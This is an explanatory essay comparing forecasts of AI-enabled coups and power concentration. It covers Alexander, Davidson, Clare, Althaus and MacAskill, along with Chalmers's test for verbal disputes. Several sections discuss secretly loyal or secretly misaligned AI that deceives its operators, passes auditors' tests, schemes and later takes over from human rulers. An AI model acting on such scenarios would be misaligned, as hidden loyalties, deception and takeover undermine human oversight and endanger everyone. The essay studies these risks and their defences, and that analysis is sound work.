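### Alexander's 20% and 30%

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander starts with a 20% chance that the first AIs to pass the point of no return will want to eliminate humanity. People could not plausibly stop them by then, so the chance that they eliminate humanity should be about the same. The 20% assumes that companies keep working on safety as much as they do now. He would say 50% if companies did only what ordinary commercial incentives encouraged.

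If those AIs do not eliminate humanity, he sees a 30% chance that something else will permanently curtail human potential. The unconditional probability of this second kind of disaster is therefore:

0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24

Adding the original 20% gives a 44% chance of one disaster or the other.

The 24% covers more than power concentration. It includes partly misaligned AI that limits humanity's future for its own reasons, AI aligned with a regime that has abhorrent values, and accidents on the way to superintelligence, such as nuclear war or an engineered disease that kills everyone. Only the abhorrent regime clearly involves rule by a few people, and Alexander does not say how much of the 30% it accounts for. If the three causes were equally likely and never overlapped, each would have a probability of 8%.

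Elsewhere in the same post, Alexander imagines a 30-year pause in AI development and gives humanity a 5% chance of destroying itself with bioweapons in that time and a 5% chance of doing so with nuclear weapons, though he calls these numbers fake. If the risks of war and disease before superintelligence were similar, they would account for about 10 of the 24 percentage points. They might be smaller, because he expects superintelligence to take less than 30 years, or larger, because a country about to lose the AI race might attack the one about to win.

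Alexander's probability of a coup could also be higher than 24%. He thinks most successful coups would probably turn out fine, so they would not count as curtailing human potential. If only a quarter of coups produced an abhorrent regime, an 8% chance of such a regime would imply a 32% chance of a coup. He probably wouldn't go that high. He can't come up with a convincing story for a corporate coup, which would require the chief executive to conspire with alignment researchers and security staff. He compares it to a hospital boss getting doctors to kill political enemies through deliberate medical errors. He finds a government coup scarier, but thinks Americans would have many chances to notice and prevent one.

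The 30% does not assume that alignment is solved either, only that AI has not eliminated humanity, which might also be true if AI were partly misaligned. Suppose Alexander gave full alignment a 60% chance, and the whole 8% for abhorrent regimes fell within that 60%. The probability of an abhorrent regime given solved alignment would then be 8/60, or about 13%, less than half of the 30% that a reader might mistakenly quote for it.

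Alexander is more explicit about a different condition, whether countries pause AI development. He puts the risk a few points above 20% without a pause and a few points below 20% allowing for a possible pause, then rounds both to 20%. Although he gives a good pause a 40% chance, allowing for one doesn't cut the risk by 40%, to 12%, because he expects a pause mostly to delay the danger and thinks pauses are more likely in worlds where alignment would have gone relatively well anyway.

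His timelines assume no nuclear war and no international pause, whereas the 30% includes nuclear war. Combining the two to get a probability for a particular decade therefore mixes estimates made under different conditions.

### When one takeover prevents another

On AXRP, Davidson gave AI takeover about the same probability as an American coup, 10%, but he did not say whether one would rule out the other. As with the company and government routes to a coup, the chance that at least one happens could be from 10% to 20%, depending on how much they overlap.

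Statisticians call events that can prevent one another *competing risks*. A patient who dies of heart disease cannot later die of cancer, so a better heart treatment can increase the number of cancer deaths without making cancer more dangerous. Similarly, an AI that took over the world would leave no government for a human group to seize. Better alignment could therefore lead to more human coups because more societies would survive long enough to have one.

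"How likely is a coup?" could be a question about the world as it is, in which AI might take over first, or about a world in which AI could not take over. Suppose a coup and an AI takeover would each have a 10% chance of happening within 30 years if the other were impossible, and both have constant, independent hazard rates. When both are possible, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. Each is equally likely to come first, so the chance of a coup that comes before any AI takeover is 9.5%.

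The difference between 10% and 9.5% hardly matters. But if each danger had a 50% chance on its own, there would be a 75% chance of at least one happening, and the chance of a coup coming first would fall from 50% to 37.5%. Soares's estimate of 77% for AI takeover leaves at most 23% for a world that people still rule. Someone who agreed with him could give human dictatorship a low probability overall while thinking it almost certain if alignment succeeded.

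A human takeover might also prevent an AI takeover. 80,000 Hours points out that a sole AI developer would have no competitors pushing it to neglect safety. But the struggle to become that developer could make everyone more reckless, and its profile does not conclude which effect is larger.

A forecaster can count both a coup and an AI takeover if the question is only about a coup in one country. A president could seize power with the help of AI systems that later seized it from the president, and the forecaster should then count both. The two are mutually exclusive if the question is who holds power permanently.

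Commenters on Forethought's report disagreed about how likely this sequence is. One argued that a successful coup would suggest that alignment was going well, because AI systems able to take over a country would have handed it to the person who gave the orders. On this view, AI would probably not have taken over in most worlds that have coups, and preventing the coup would usually leave nobody in control of everything. Another replied that misaligned systems might keep a human ruler for as long as one was useful, and that a society that had failed to prevent a coup almost nobody wanted had probably neglected alignment too.

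The first commenter conceded that the answer partly depends on definitions. Suppose AI systems are certain to end up in control but temporarily obey a dictator because doing so makes foreign governments easier to deal with, and the dictator believes the coup succeeded. One forecaster could count this as a human takeover and another as an AI takeover, even if they agreed about every event.

### What plotters believe about their AI

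Solving alignment seems to make coups easier. Filan raised this with Davidson on AXRP, observing that a president with a loyal robot army would be relying on AI that does what a person wants, which is what alignment researchers hope to achieve.

Davidson replied that the president's beliefs about alignment matter most. A president who knew the robots were misaligned would be unwise to arm them, but one who wrongly thought they were aligned might do so, and the coup could still work. Misaligned AI would then be well placed to replace the new dictator.

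| | The AI is aligned | The AI is secretly misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| **Plotters trust it** | A coup can succeed, and its leaders can keep power | A coup can succeed, but the AI may later take over |
| **Plotters do not trust it** | They may give up a plan that would have worked | They may give up a plan that would have ended in AI takeover |

Davidson therefore did not think that solving alignment would make a coup much more likely, except to the extent that people knew it had been solved. He agreed that solving alignment would increase the risk if everyone would otherwise have known that AI was unreliable.

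An invented example shows how much this matters. Say a coup has a 20% chance if potential plotters trust their AI and a 2% chance if they do not. If alignment succeeds, they trust it 90% of the time. If alignment fails, they wrongly trust it 70% of the time:

P(coup | A) = 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 2% = 18.2%

P(coup | not A) = 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 2% = 14.6%

Alignment makes little difference to the chance of a coup in this example. If AI later replaced the new rulers in half of the cases where alignment had failed, the chance of a coup whose leaders kept power would be 18.2% with alignment and 7.3% without it. Assuming that alignment is solved can therefore change estimates of lasting human rule much more than estimates of coups.

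Filan then gave a reason to think corporate coups are less likely. A company that gave its AI a secret loyalty would have shown that AI can hide its real goals, so its executives should worry that the AI was deceiving them too. Even if they were 95% sure of its loyalty, they would be taking a 1 in 20 chance of helping AI take over, and they already have comfortable lives to lose.

Davidson was not convinced, because the company would have taught the AI to pass outside auditors' tests, and that would not show that it could pass more sophisticated internal tests it had never seen. He also expects secret loyalties to become possible before AI can successfully scheme for itself. A scheming AI would have to work out alone how to pass every test and when to act, while a company could have a million AI systems plan the deception and train the new model to carry it out. If he is right, plotters will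 for a time have fairly good reasons to trust a secretly loyal AI.

Davidson also asked how much additional risk the plotters would take. If a company had already decided to release a model despite a 5% chance that it was misaligned, training it to be loyal to the chief executive would not obviously raise that 5%. Filan answered that a coup would also require the company to spread its AI further and faster than it otherwise would. Davidson called this a good point that he had not thought of, because the plot might fail if a rival's AI controlled half the army. A company that was too worried about misalignment to put its AI in the army would have the same reason to keep it out when planning a coup.

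Fear of misalignment is a weak deterrent to plotters if companies are going to deploy their AI everywhere anyway, as Davidson expects. Filan accepted that it was unlikely to deter a company planning to deploy slightly more AI than it otherwise would have. The two mostly agreed that this fear can deter plotters, but how much it does depends on how cautious AI companies and armies are before anybody starts to plot.

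Davidson's 10% already allows for plotters distrusting their AI systems, which was one of his reasons for thinking an attempt might fail. Lowering the estimate again for that distrust would count it twice. Multiplying it by the probability that alignment is solved would also be a mistake, because the 10% appears to be an unconditional estimate, although he never called it that.

Distrust could also weaken the economic routes to concentrated power. 80,000 Hours notes that people who thought AI was misaligned would use less of it, which would reduce its effect on the economy. A company is unlikely to outgrow the rest of the world if customers are afraid to use its AI.

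Alignment research could raise or lower the risk of dictatorship. If the first invented forecaster raised her probability that alignment is solved from 70% to 80% and changed nothing else, her probability of concentrated power would rise from 15.5% to 17%. But the research could change her other inputs too. For example, audits for hidden goals can find an AI's loyalty to a chief executive as well as goals it developed by itself. If such audits also reduced the chance of concentrated power given solved alignment from 20% to 15%, her total would fall to 13%. Davidson thinks most measures against AI takeover also help prevent concentrated power, and vice versa. The main exception he sees is merging all AI development into one project, which might make AI takeover less likely but could give a few people control of the only advanced AI.

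### Obedient AI and AI that refuses

"Solved alignment" can mean that AI obeys whoever operates it, or that AI would refuse to help anyone seize power. The definition used so far does not settle which, because it mentions the people who build or operate a system, who might want different things in a coup. For example, if a military robot designed to obey the law refuses a president's illegal order, it does what its builders intended but not what its operator wants.

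The invented forecaster's 20% could be an average over both possibilities. Suppose her 70% for solved alignment consists of a 50% chance of AI that obeys whoever is in charge and a 20% chance of AI that refuses to help with power grabs. She puts the risk of concentrated power at 27% with obedient AI and 2.5% with AI that refuses:

(0.5 × 27% + 0.2 × 2.5%) / 0.7 = 20%

She could then give 27%, 2.5% or 20% as the risk "if alignment is solved", depending on what the person asking meant by it.

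In *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, Davidson draws a related distinction between an AI's values and its *corrigibility*, meaning its willingness to cooperate with people and let them correct it. An AI takeover would be strong evidence that the AI was not corrigible, but only moderate evidence that its values were bad, since training might give an AI good values without making it corrigible. Conversely, an AI that helped a dictator take over would have shown that it was obedient, at least to the dictator, but not that it had good values.

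AI systems' refusal to help might not be enough to stop a coup. Davidson told AXRP that plotters could succeed if 10% of military AI systems were secretly loyal to them and the other 90% were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis, because the inactive systems would not help either side. He suggested putting AI from two companies in each military robot, with one controlling it and the other able to shut it down, so that a plotter would have to corrupt both.

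An AI might also help without recognising what it was helping with. Building a surveillance state involves many narrow tasks, and a system given only one of them might have no reason to refuse. Davidson thought this would make it complicated to sell autocratic governments AI that was restricted from being used in a coup.

Filan raised the opposite worry, that AI might follow the law too strictly. The United States exists because colonists broke British law, and an army of law-abiding machines might have stopped them. Davidson admitted that he hadn't thought much about how often lawbreaking has led to something good. But he said that a country that automates its army will decide, carefully or not, whom the army supports in a constitutional crisis. He suggested that AI could predict how Supreme Court judges would rule if they were acting in good faith. The good-faith condition matters because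 the judges might support a coup, and an AI that followed their actual rulings would then help them.

A forecaster who assumes that AI will refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power also has to say how it would judge legitimacy. Two forecasters could both make this assumption, but one might expect AI to side with the president whenever the law was unclear and the other might expect it to do nothing. The first should give a higher probability of an executive coup.

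### Estimates that state their condition

Some writers assume that alignment is solved but do not give a probability of rule by a few people. One online overview of power concentration assumes that AI reliably does what its operators want, but it is presented as a map of the problem, not a forecast. Another essay argues that superintelligence would end liberal democracy "by strong default" even if alignment were solved. It doesn't say how likely that is, and a country could stop being a liberal democracy without being ruled by a few people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also assumes solved alignment in its ten-to-one guess, but that guess is a ratio, not a probability.

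Other estimates depend on a different condition. MIT AI Risk's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which people can typically revise their answers over several rounds after seeing the group's. The experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of producing catastrophic outcomes within five years "under current trajectories". They also ranked power centralisation among the five risks with the most severe expected harms.

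"Current trajectories" presumably means that governments and companies continue roughly as they are. The phrase leaves open whether their work on alignment succeeds. An expert would have to weight both possibilities by their probabilities, so someone with the invented forecaster's beliefs should answer 15.5%, not 20%.

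## Whether rule by a democracy or a broad coalition counts as a catastrophe

An estimate of the chance of a catastrophic concentration of power depends on which concentrations count as catastrophes. Almost everyone would count a brutal global dictatorship, but fewer people would count a democracy more powerful than all other countries combined, or a world government that countries had joined voluntarily. If those last two outcomes are more likely than a global dictatorship, counting them could make an estimate several times higher.

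### Number, legitimacy and conduct

People may object to a concentration of power because few people hold it, because of how they gained it, or because of what they do with it. These objections do not always apply together. A dictator might treat everyone well, a company's executives might come to rule through lawful purchases, and a democracy's voters might choose to exploit foreigners.

Whether power is broadly shared in a democracy depends on which population is counted. If the United States dominated the world, its roughly 340 million people would be a very large group to share power, but they are only about 4% of the world's population, and the other 96% would have no vote in US elections. A government can also be legitimate at home while it controls countries whose citizens never agreed to its rule.

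Suppose a forecaster estimates a 40% chance that one actor will have more power than the rest of the world combined by 2100. The table divides that 40% among four cases and shows how many percentage points each objection covers.

| Who dominates | Probability | Few people rule | They gained power illegitimately | They treat people badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dictator | 4% | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| A company's leadership | 6% | 6 | 3 | 2 |
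| A democratic country | 20% | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| An alliance or world government | 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | **40%** | **10** | **13** | **10** |

She should say 40% if any hegemon counts as a catastrophe, 13% if only illegitimate ones do, and 10% if only rule by a few people does. She should also say 10% if only bad treatment counts, but rule by a few people accounts for just four of those ten percentage points, because she expects most bad treatment to come from democracies and alliances. Two people could therefore publish the same estimate while worrying about largely different outcomes.

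### How a dominant democracy might behave

MacAskill expects one country or alliance to become far more powerful than all others. In the interview published by The Cognitive Revolution, Davidson described how the United States could reach that position. It produces about 25% of world output. If American AI replaced workers everywhere, much of the money now paid in wages would go to American companies, raising that share above 50%. China's lead in robots might prevent American companies from capturing the income from physical work.

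Accelerating growth could then widen the gap. Davidson said that the world economy once took thousands of years to double and recently took about 30, and that full automation could shorten doubling times again. The largest economy would be furthest along this path and so grow fastest. If the American economy started at ten times the size of Britain's and doubled every 10 years while Britain's doubled every 20, it would be twenty times the size of Britain's after two decades. Davidson thinks the United States could very likely exceed 90% of world output if it kept exclusive control of smarter-than-human AI. For comparison, the British Empire at its peak had about 25% of the world's people and the Mongols had about 30%, according to 80,000 Hours.

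A country that is able to dominate others may not do so. On AXRP, Davidson said that if the United States avoids a coup, it will probably not take all economic and strategic power for its own citizens. He said many influential American groups are committed to democracy and trade, and think well of countries such as the United Kingdom. American companies would also compete to sell AI abroad, which would lower the price foreigners paid. A dictator could set foreign policy with no regard for anyone else and force every company to charge an extortionate price.

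His argument about prices depends on competition, and would be much weaker if one company had a monopoly or if the government restricted exports for security reasons. Cheap AI would also make foreigners richer without giving them any say over American decisions. His argument about American attitudes depends on voters and officials keeping those attitudes after their country no longer needs allies.

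Davidson also described ways an American democracy might behave much worse. It could sell India AI systems secretly loyal to the United States, or help chosen Indian politicians gain power by giving them exclusive access to superintelligent AI. It could also conquer countries by force. In each case, Americans might still have free elections while people elsewhere lived under governments that Americans had imposed. A forecaster who counted only coups in the United States would count none of these cases.

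### The case for a democratic lead

Davidson thinks democracies should do everything they can to stop AI development from moving to autocracies. He suggests removing red tape so that AI and robotics companies stay, and using export controls to keep the technology out of other countries. He argues that illegitimate power will be easier to get in autocracies, whereas democracies spread power and have served their citizens very well.

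Autocracies have often failed because one flawed person makes big mistakes and nobody dares to object. Davidson worries that AI will reduce this handicap. A dictator could get much better advice and even keep free markets while using loyal AI to control the most important decisions. If so, democracies cannot rely on autocracies to fall behind.

A democracy could lead without becoming dominant, but there is a case for its dominance. If MacAskill is right that some country or alliance will become far more powerful than the rest, it seems better for that country or alliance to be democratic. A democracy that was ahead but unwilling to intervene abroad might also allow permanent tyranny elsewhere. In one of Davidson's scenarios, China develops very powerful AI a few years after the United States, and Xi Jinping uses it to make his rule unassailable. The two countries then compete or strike a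 deal, and China remains a dictatorship indefinitely. In its profile of power concentration, 80,000 Hours adds that great-power war would no longer be a risk if one country held all the power, and that fewer people could misuse dangerous technology if only one actor had it.

The main argument against democratic dominance is that it would put everyone at risk from a failure in one country. Suppose one democracy dominates the world and has a 10% chance of becoming a permanent dictatorship, while the alternative is four equally strong powers that each have a 30% chance. On average, dictators would control 10% of the world with one power and 30% with four. But the chance that dictators would control the whole world is 10% with one power and only about 0.8% (0.3⁴) with four, if the four outcomes are independent.

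The better choice in this example depends partly on what free countries could do for the others. If they could shelter refugees, show that a better life was possible and eventually help a dictatorship change, keeping at least one country free would be very valuable. If every dictatorship were permanent and no one could leave, the average share of people living under dictators would matter more.

MacAskill gives another reason for caution in his Forethought essay, which is that competition with other countries has historically pushed governments to change, and even a democratic hegemon would lose that pressure. He thinks it would probably also try to make its position permanent. Its voters might then preserve their moral mistakes as well as their freedoms. One commenter on *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* was not even confident that it would be good for the American government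 to control the world.

The race for dominance could also make countries more reckless, so the benefit of ending great-power war would come only after a period when such a war might be more likely.

Policies can also favour democracies without favouring any single one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) proposes spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties within and between countries. This would make it harder for one democracy, or someone who seized control of it, to deny AI to the others. It might also slow the democracies down compared with a rival that put everything in one place.

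### Alliances and world government

An alliance or world government could begin with everyone's consent and still end in tyranny. Clare imagines countries peacefully and democratically giving more power to international institutions in order to trade, avoid wars and control dangerous technologies. A totalitarian movement could then capture those institutions, as similar movements have captured democratic countries, and no foreign power would be left to defeat it. Caplan is particularly concerned that fear of climate change, pandemics or AI could lead governments to accept widespread surveillance, which a later tyrant could use.

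Clare thinks the world may need strong global institutions to manage catastrophic risks, but says he is unsure how to weigh those risks against the dangers of the institutions themselves. He suggests working out which problems individual countries can handle, so that global institutions need fewer powers.

An estimate can change greatly depending on whether a world government counts as a catastrophe from its founding or only after tyrants capture it. Someone who shared Caplan's 25% estimate for a world with only one country, but considered any single world government a catastrophe, would put the probability of catastrophe in that case at 100%, four times as high. Most of the additional probability would come from governments that Caplan does not expect to become lasting totalitarian regimes.

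An alliance could also restrict later generations' choices without anyone seizing control. MacAskill suggests that countries could use AI to enforce a treaty indefinitely, with each country checking that the others' military and police systems would obey it. Such a treaty could prevent war and guarantee that no member dominated the rest. But he also thinks a commitment to a few minimal moral rules could gradually lead to much more extensive ones. Someone who mainly wants to prevent tyranny might welcome the treaty, while someone who wants later generations to be free to change course might oppose it.

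### Whether more rulers are better

Davidson thinks rule by ten people would be better than rule by one, and rule by a hundred better still, though he considers all three bad. A larger group would represent more moral views, and its members would have to deliberate and compromise. It would also be somewhat less likely to consist entirely of psychopaths. MacAskill similarly argues that people with different moral views can often make deals that give each side most of what it wants, whereas a single dictator has nobody to make deals with.

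Whether a group of rulers is safer than a single ruler depends on how the group makes decisions. Suppose each person who might seize power has a 20% chance of caring about everyone else's interests. A group of ten then has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of including at least one person who does, compared with 20% for a single ruler. If one member can bargain for decent treatment of the public, the larger group is much safer. But under strict majority rule, at least six of the ten would need to care about other people, and the chance of that is only about 0.6%, so ten rulers could be worse than one.

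The calculation assumes that the members are independent, although a leader would probably choose like-minded allies. It also assumes that the larger group's members are no better on average. If joining a group of ten takes less ruthlessness than seizing power alone, as Davidson expects, the 20% should be higher for the group.

Davidson also judges potential rulers by their competence and openness to other views. He expects the heads of AI companies to be more competent rulers than heads of state, though he thinks some of them are too dogmatic to take good advice. A ruler could also demand AI advisers that agreed with everything, which would make even superhuman advice useless. He thinks the most important value in a ruler is a willingness to let many ideologies develop and learn from one another instead of imposing their own plan for society.

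### How a secure ruler would behave

In his Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander is optimistic about the outcome of successful coups partly because he thinks a secure ruler in a very rich world would have no reason for brutality except sadism, and most people are not that sadistic. He also expects humanity to settle other stars, leaving most people too far away for the dictator to control.

Hadshar also considers whether the path to power might select for unusually competent people, or for someone who took control reluctantly to stop a dangerous race. She is largely unconvinced, because people willing to seize power probably have other bad traits, and rulers who start with good intentions would face no consequences for abandoning them. Spite and fanaticism could also persist after the practical reasons for cruelty are gone.

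Alexander's claim that most people are not very sadistic is about people in general, but successful plotters are not a random sample. MacAskill thinks they are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. Suppose 2% of people would be cruel even if they had absolute security, and that such people are ten times as likely as everybody else to seize power. Their share of successful plotters would be:

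(0.02 × 10) / (0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 1) ≈ 17%

Even with such strong selection, about five in six dictators would not be cruel for the sake of cruelty. Alexander could therefore be right about most coups, but the other sixth could still be terrible enough to dominate any assessment of the risk.

The argument about distant stars also has a gap. MacAskill expects the spacecraft that settle them to be able to carry AI and robots, which could build an industrial base and then receive further instructions. A dictator could send loyal AI systems with the settlers or ahead of them. The settlers would then still be subject to machines carrying out the dictator's earlier orders, even though the speed of light would delay new ones.

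A secure ruler might do great harm without being cruel. In the discussion of Davidson's essay, one commenter argued that historical conquerors spared many people because they needed their cooperation, and that Hitler might have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could easily have replaced people with machines he preferred. Another commenter replied that most human desires, including the desire to be loved or feared, are about other people, and that AI substitutes probably would not satisfy a ruler. The first commenter answered that AI companions could be friendlier, funnier and more interesting than humans. People's safety under an indifferent ruler could depend on which commenter is right.

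Even a comfortable society could lose a great deal. Hadshar asks readers to imagine that the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy. People in such a world might be rich and healthy but unable to correct their rulers' mistakes. MacAskill expects that a future dictator could design new generations to support the regime, in which case people might not even want to correct them. The lack of prisons and secret police would then be poor evidence that things had gone well.

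How much value such a future would lose also depends on how much people care about freedom for its own sake. Two people could agree that a dictator would make everyone healthy and rich but disagree about whether that future had lost 5% or 60% of its value.

### Human rulers compared with AI rulers

Some writers judge human dictatorship by comparing it with AI takeover. In *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, first published in January 2025, Davidson leaned towards the view that AI takeover would be less bad. He argued that evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in humans, whereas companies train AI to be kind and honest and can monitor it closely. He added that human rulers might want revenge or enjoy causing pain, and he expected them to make more disastrous mistakes than an AI capable of taking over.

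He acknowledged that the AI systems of the time might be a poor guide to later ones, because companies were likely to do much more training on automated tasks that reward success instead of kindness. AI trained this way might use the future for things that people consider worthless. He also accepted an argument that Alexander later made, that a human ruler might behave better once in secure control.

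Several commenters disagreed with Davidson's conclusion. One thought that AI systems often learn goals quite different from those their trainers intended, and that an AI that took over would be much more likely than a human to cause extinction. Another found that his own arguments made human takeover look better on average, though with significant uncertainty.

The size of a loss depends on the alternative. Suppose a future shaped by many people is worth 100, one under a human dictator 40, and one under AI rule 20. The future under the dictator is 60 worse than the first, but if the dictator's coup prevented an AI takeover, it made the future 20 better. Someone could therefore consistently call a coup a catastrophe and still prefer it to what would otherwise have happened. Davidson would probably rank AI rule above a human dictator.

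### From expected loss to a probability of catastrophe

*Expected loss* is the probability of an event multiplied by the average share of the future's value that it would destroy. Suppose two people both give an American coup a 10% probability. The optimist thinks that a coup would forfeit 10% of the future's value on average, and the pessimist thinks 90%:

Optimist: 10% × 10% = 1%

Pessimist: 10% × 90% = 9%

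The pessimist's expected loss is nine times as large. The two people would also give different probabilities of a *catastrophic* coup, because their values differ and each counts only the coups they consider damaging enough.

For example, suppose the optimist thinks that nine coups in ten would reduce the future's value by 2% and the tenth would reduce it by 82%, for an average loss of 10%. The pessimist thinks that one in twenty would reduce it by 14% and the rest by 94%, for an average loss of 90%. The table shows the probability each should give for a catastrophic coup under different cut-offs.

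| Smallest loss that counts as a catastrophe | Optimist's probability | Pessimist's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the future's value | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 90% | 0% | 9.5% |

The two appear to agree completely when the cut-off is low, but to disagree about how likely a catastrophe is when it is higher, even though neither has changed any belief about how often coups will succeed. Alexander's 30% depends partly on such a cut-off, because it counts only outcomes that permanently curtail human potential.

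A cut-off can also exclude outcomes that are likely but only moderately bad. If a forecaster sees a 20% chance of a dominant democracy and thinks it would reduce the future's value by 5%, the expected loss is 1%, the same as the optimist's expected loss from coups. With a cut-off of 50%, her estimate would exclude the dominant democracy.

A loss can exceed 100% if the future becomes worse than nothing. Suppose a good future has a value of 100, and one coup in twenty led to a future with a value of −100. Each of those coups would lose 200% of the value of a good future, and together they would add ten percentage points to the average loss from a coup. Someone could agree with Alexander that nearly all coups would end well and still find the expected loss large.

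The scale on which people measure value matters too. Davidson told AXRP that a coup in a weak country would be awful for the people there but might matter much less from what he called a hard-nosed long-term perspective, because the country would probably never control any of the stars. It could matter more if the country's dictator made a deal with a stronger country and kept power permanently. A forecaster who measured harm by the number of people oppressed this century would count many more catastrophes than one who measured it by humanity's share of the galaxy.

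### What AI companies rule out

AI companies face some of the same choices when they promise not to help concentrate power. OpenAI's charter commits it to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". The word "unduly" implies that some concentration is acceptable, but the charter does not specify how much, or whether the test is the number of rulers, their legitimacy or their conduct. The commitment would clearly rule out helping a violent dictator, but it is unclear whether it would rule out helping an elected government become a hegemon.

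OpenAI's later statements put more emphasis on how many people hold power. In *Our principles* (2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to resist the consolidation of power "in the hands of the few". He contrasted a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence with one in which power is decentralised among people, and said that key decisions about AI should be made democratically. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) said that governments and individuals, as well as companies, should not concentrate power.

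Altman and Pachocki also want an international organisation that could coordinate leading AI projects and make it possible to slow them down when necessary. Clare thinks the world may need this kind of institution, but that tyrants might capture it. The two positions are compatible if many countries control the organisation and its powers are narrow. But a forecaster who counted any powerful global body as concentrated power would consider OpenAI's proposal part of the risk.

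Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values that Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to have, whereas OpenAI's charter describes how a company should behave. Anthropic uses the constitution in training, and its primary audience is Claude itself. A rule against concentrating power is harder for a model to apply than for a company. A company can look at who its customers are and what they have done over several years, but a model may see only a request to write a speech or plan a purchase. It can sometimes tell that a person is breaking the law or deceiving the public, but it usually cannot tell how many people will end up in charge or how they will behave once their power is secure.

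Anthropic also says that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document. A forecaster therefore cannot treat a written prohibition as proof that an AI will refuse to help with a coup, even if everyone agrees on what it means.

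## Which disagreements are about words and which are about the world

Two forecasters who give different probabilities of power concentration may expect different things to happen, or they may only be using the same words for different events. In the second case their disagreement is *verbal* and disappears when both state their claims without the disputed word. *Verbal Disputes*, a 2011 paper by the philosopher David Chalmers, describes a test for telling the two cases apart.

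### Chalmers's test

Chalmers borrows an example from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel moves around the trunk, always keeping the trunk between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "going round" means. He does if it means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it, because the squirrel always faces the tree, and therefore the man. People who argue about this already agree where the man and the squirrel are at every moment, so watching for longer would not settle the argument.

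To test whether a disagreement is about a word or about the world, the two sides stop using the disputed word and look for a claim they still disagree about that would settle at least part of the original argument. If they find one, the argument was at least partly about the world; otherwise, it was probably about the word. For example, two people who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet may have nothing left to argue about once they stop using the word "planet".

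When people disagree about what something is, Chalmers suggests replacing the disputed word with numbered versions, one for each side's definition. In a dispute over what a coup is, the two sides could talk about coup-1 and coup-2, and ask whether they expect different things of either. Chalmers argues that once they agree on everything else about both, the question of which is really a coup is only about how to use the word.

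Whether a disagreement is about words or about the world depends on who is arguing, since the same sentence can divide one pair of people over the facts and another over what its words mean. Chalmers also points out that people can seem to agree only because they mean different things. Clare's and Caplan's similar figures for a single century look like this kind of agreement.

As Cohnitz (2020) puts it in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, the right response to a merely verbal dispute is to declare it over. Chalmers makes an exception when something important depends on the word itself. A court may have to decide what counts as murder, and calling an act torture changes how people respond to it. Calling something a coup can also change how people respond, because soldiers who would refuse to join a coup might follow identical orders that they believed were lawful. People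 in a constitutional crisis would therefore have good reason to fight over the word, but two forecasters can settle the matter by agreeing on a definition.

### Clare and Althaus

Clare first put the chance of a totalitarian regime controlling the world indefinitely at 1 in 30,000, and Althaus replied with "perhaps even more than 1%" for a regime that controls part of the future. If neither may say "totalitarian" or "control the future", they have to describe two events:

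- **Event 1:** One group gains enough power to defeat or coerce all its rivals, and rules all or much of the world for many millennia.
- **Event 2:** A cruel regime permanently holds a significant share of the universe, while other governments may hold the rest.

Althaus agrees that Event 1 is very unlikely, and Clare's calculation leaves out regimes that rule only their own country. Neither has estimated the two events separately, so their original estimates could differ even if they agree on how likely each event is.

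Clare and Althaus still disagree about how other governments would behave. Clare's low estimate relies on the claim that, roughly, most other powerful governments would make large sacrifices to stop a dictatorship that was about to become impossible to remove. In his profile for 80,000 Hours, he suggests that a large part of NATO's military spending, which was almost $1.2 trillion in 2023, might count as work against such a regime. Althaus doubts that autocracies would join in, since they often help one another.

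Some of Clare's evidence supports Althaus. The research institute V-Dem classifies about half the world's countries as autocratic, so "most other countries" would have to include many governments that do not object to autocracy in principle, though they might still object to a neighbour that could conquer them. Clare also says that practically none of the institutions he counts are watching for a technological breakthrough that leads to permanent rule. The $1.2 trillion therefore measures how much the resisters could spend, not whether they would act in time.

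A smaller disagreement concerns what to worry about. Althaus says his scenario matters much more to people who prioritize preventing suffering than to people who mainly hope for an excellent future. Someone in the second group could accept his 1% estimate and still spend their time on something else.

### Davidson and Clare

Davidson's estimate of 10% for an American coup, given in the interview published by The Cognitive Revolution, does not contradict Clare's estimate of 0.3% for worldwide entrenchment, because they are estimates of different events. They appear to disagree only if someone describes both as "the risk that AI helps someone take over".

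The two numbers could still be hard for one person to believe together. Let *K* be an AI-enabled coup in the United States within 30 years, and let *W* be the event in Clare's calculation, in which anybody, anywhere, gains a decisive advantage and entrenches their rule within about a century. Cases in which both happen cannot be more likely than *W* alone:

P(K) × P(W | K) ≤ P(W)

P(W | K) ≤ 0.3% / 10% = 3%

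Anyone who accepts both figures must therefore think that at most 3% of American coups would lead to worldwide entrenchment. The limit is that high only if none of the 0.3% comes from regimes that begin in China, Russia or a world government. If half of it did, the limit would be 1.5%.

Davidson's arguments suggest a higher figure. On AXRP, he ranked AI-enabled coups as the second most important danger of AI, below AI takeover and above terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, because he found it easier to see how a coup could have very long-lasting effects. He said people who seized power could keep it, whereas it would be hard for a biological attack to kill everyone, and people would be using AI to build defences. He also thought a dictator would be more likely than a democracy to use an American lead in AI to dominate other countries. These arguments don't provide a probability,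 but somebody who found them persuasive would probably choose a figure above 3%. If they chose 20%, a 10% chance of a coup would imply at least a 2% chance of worldwide entrenchment, more than six times Clare's estimate.

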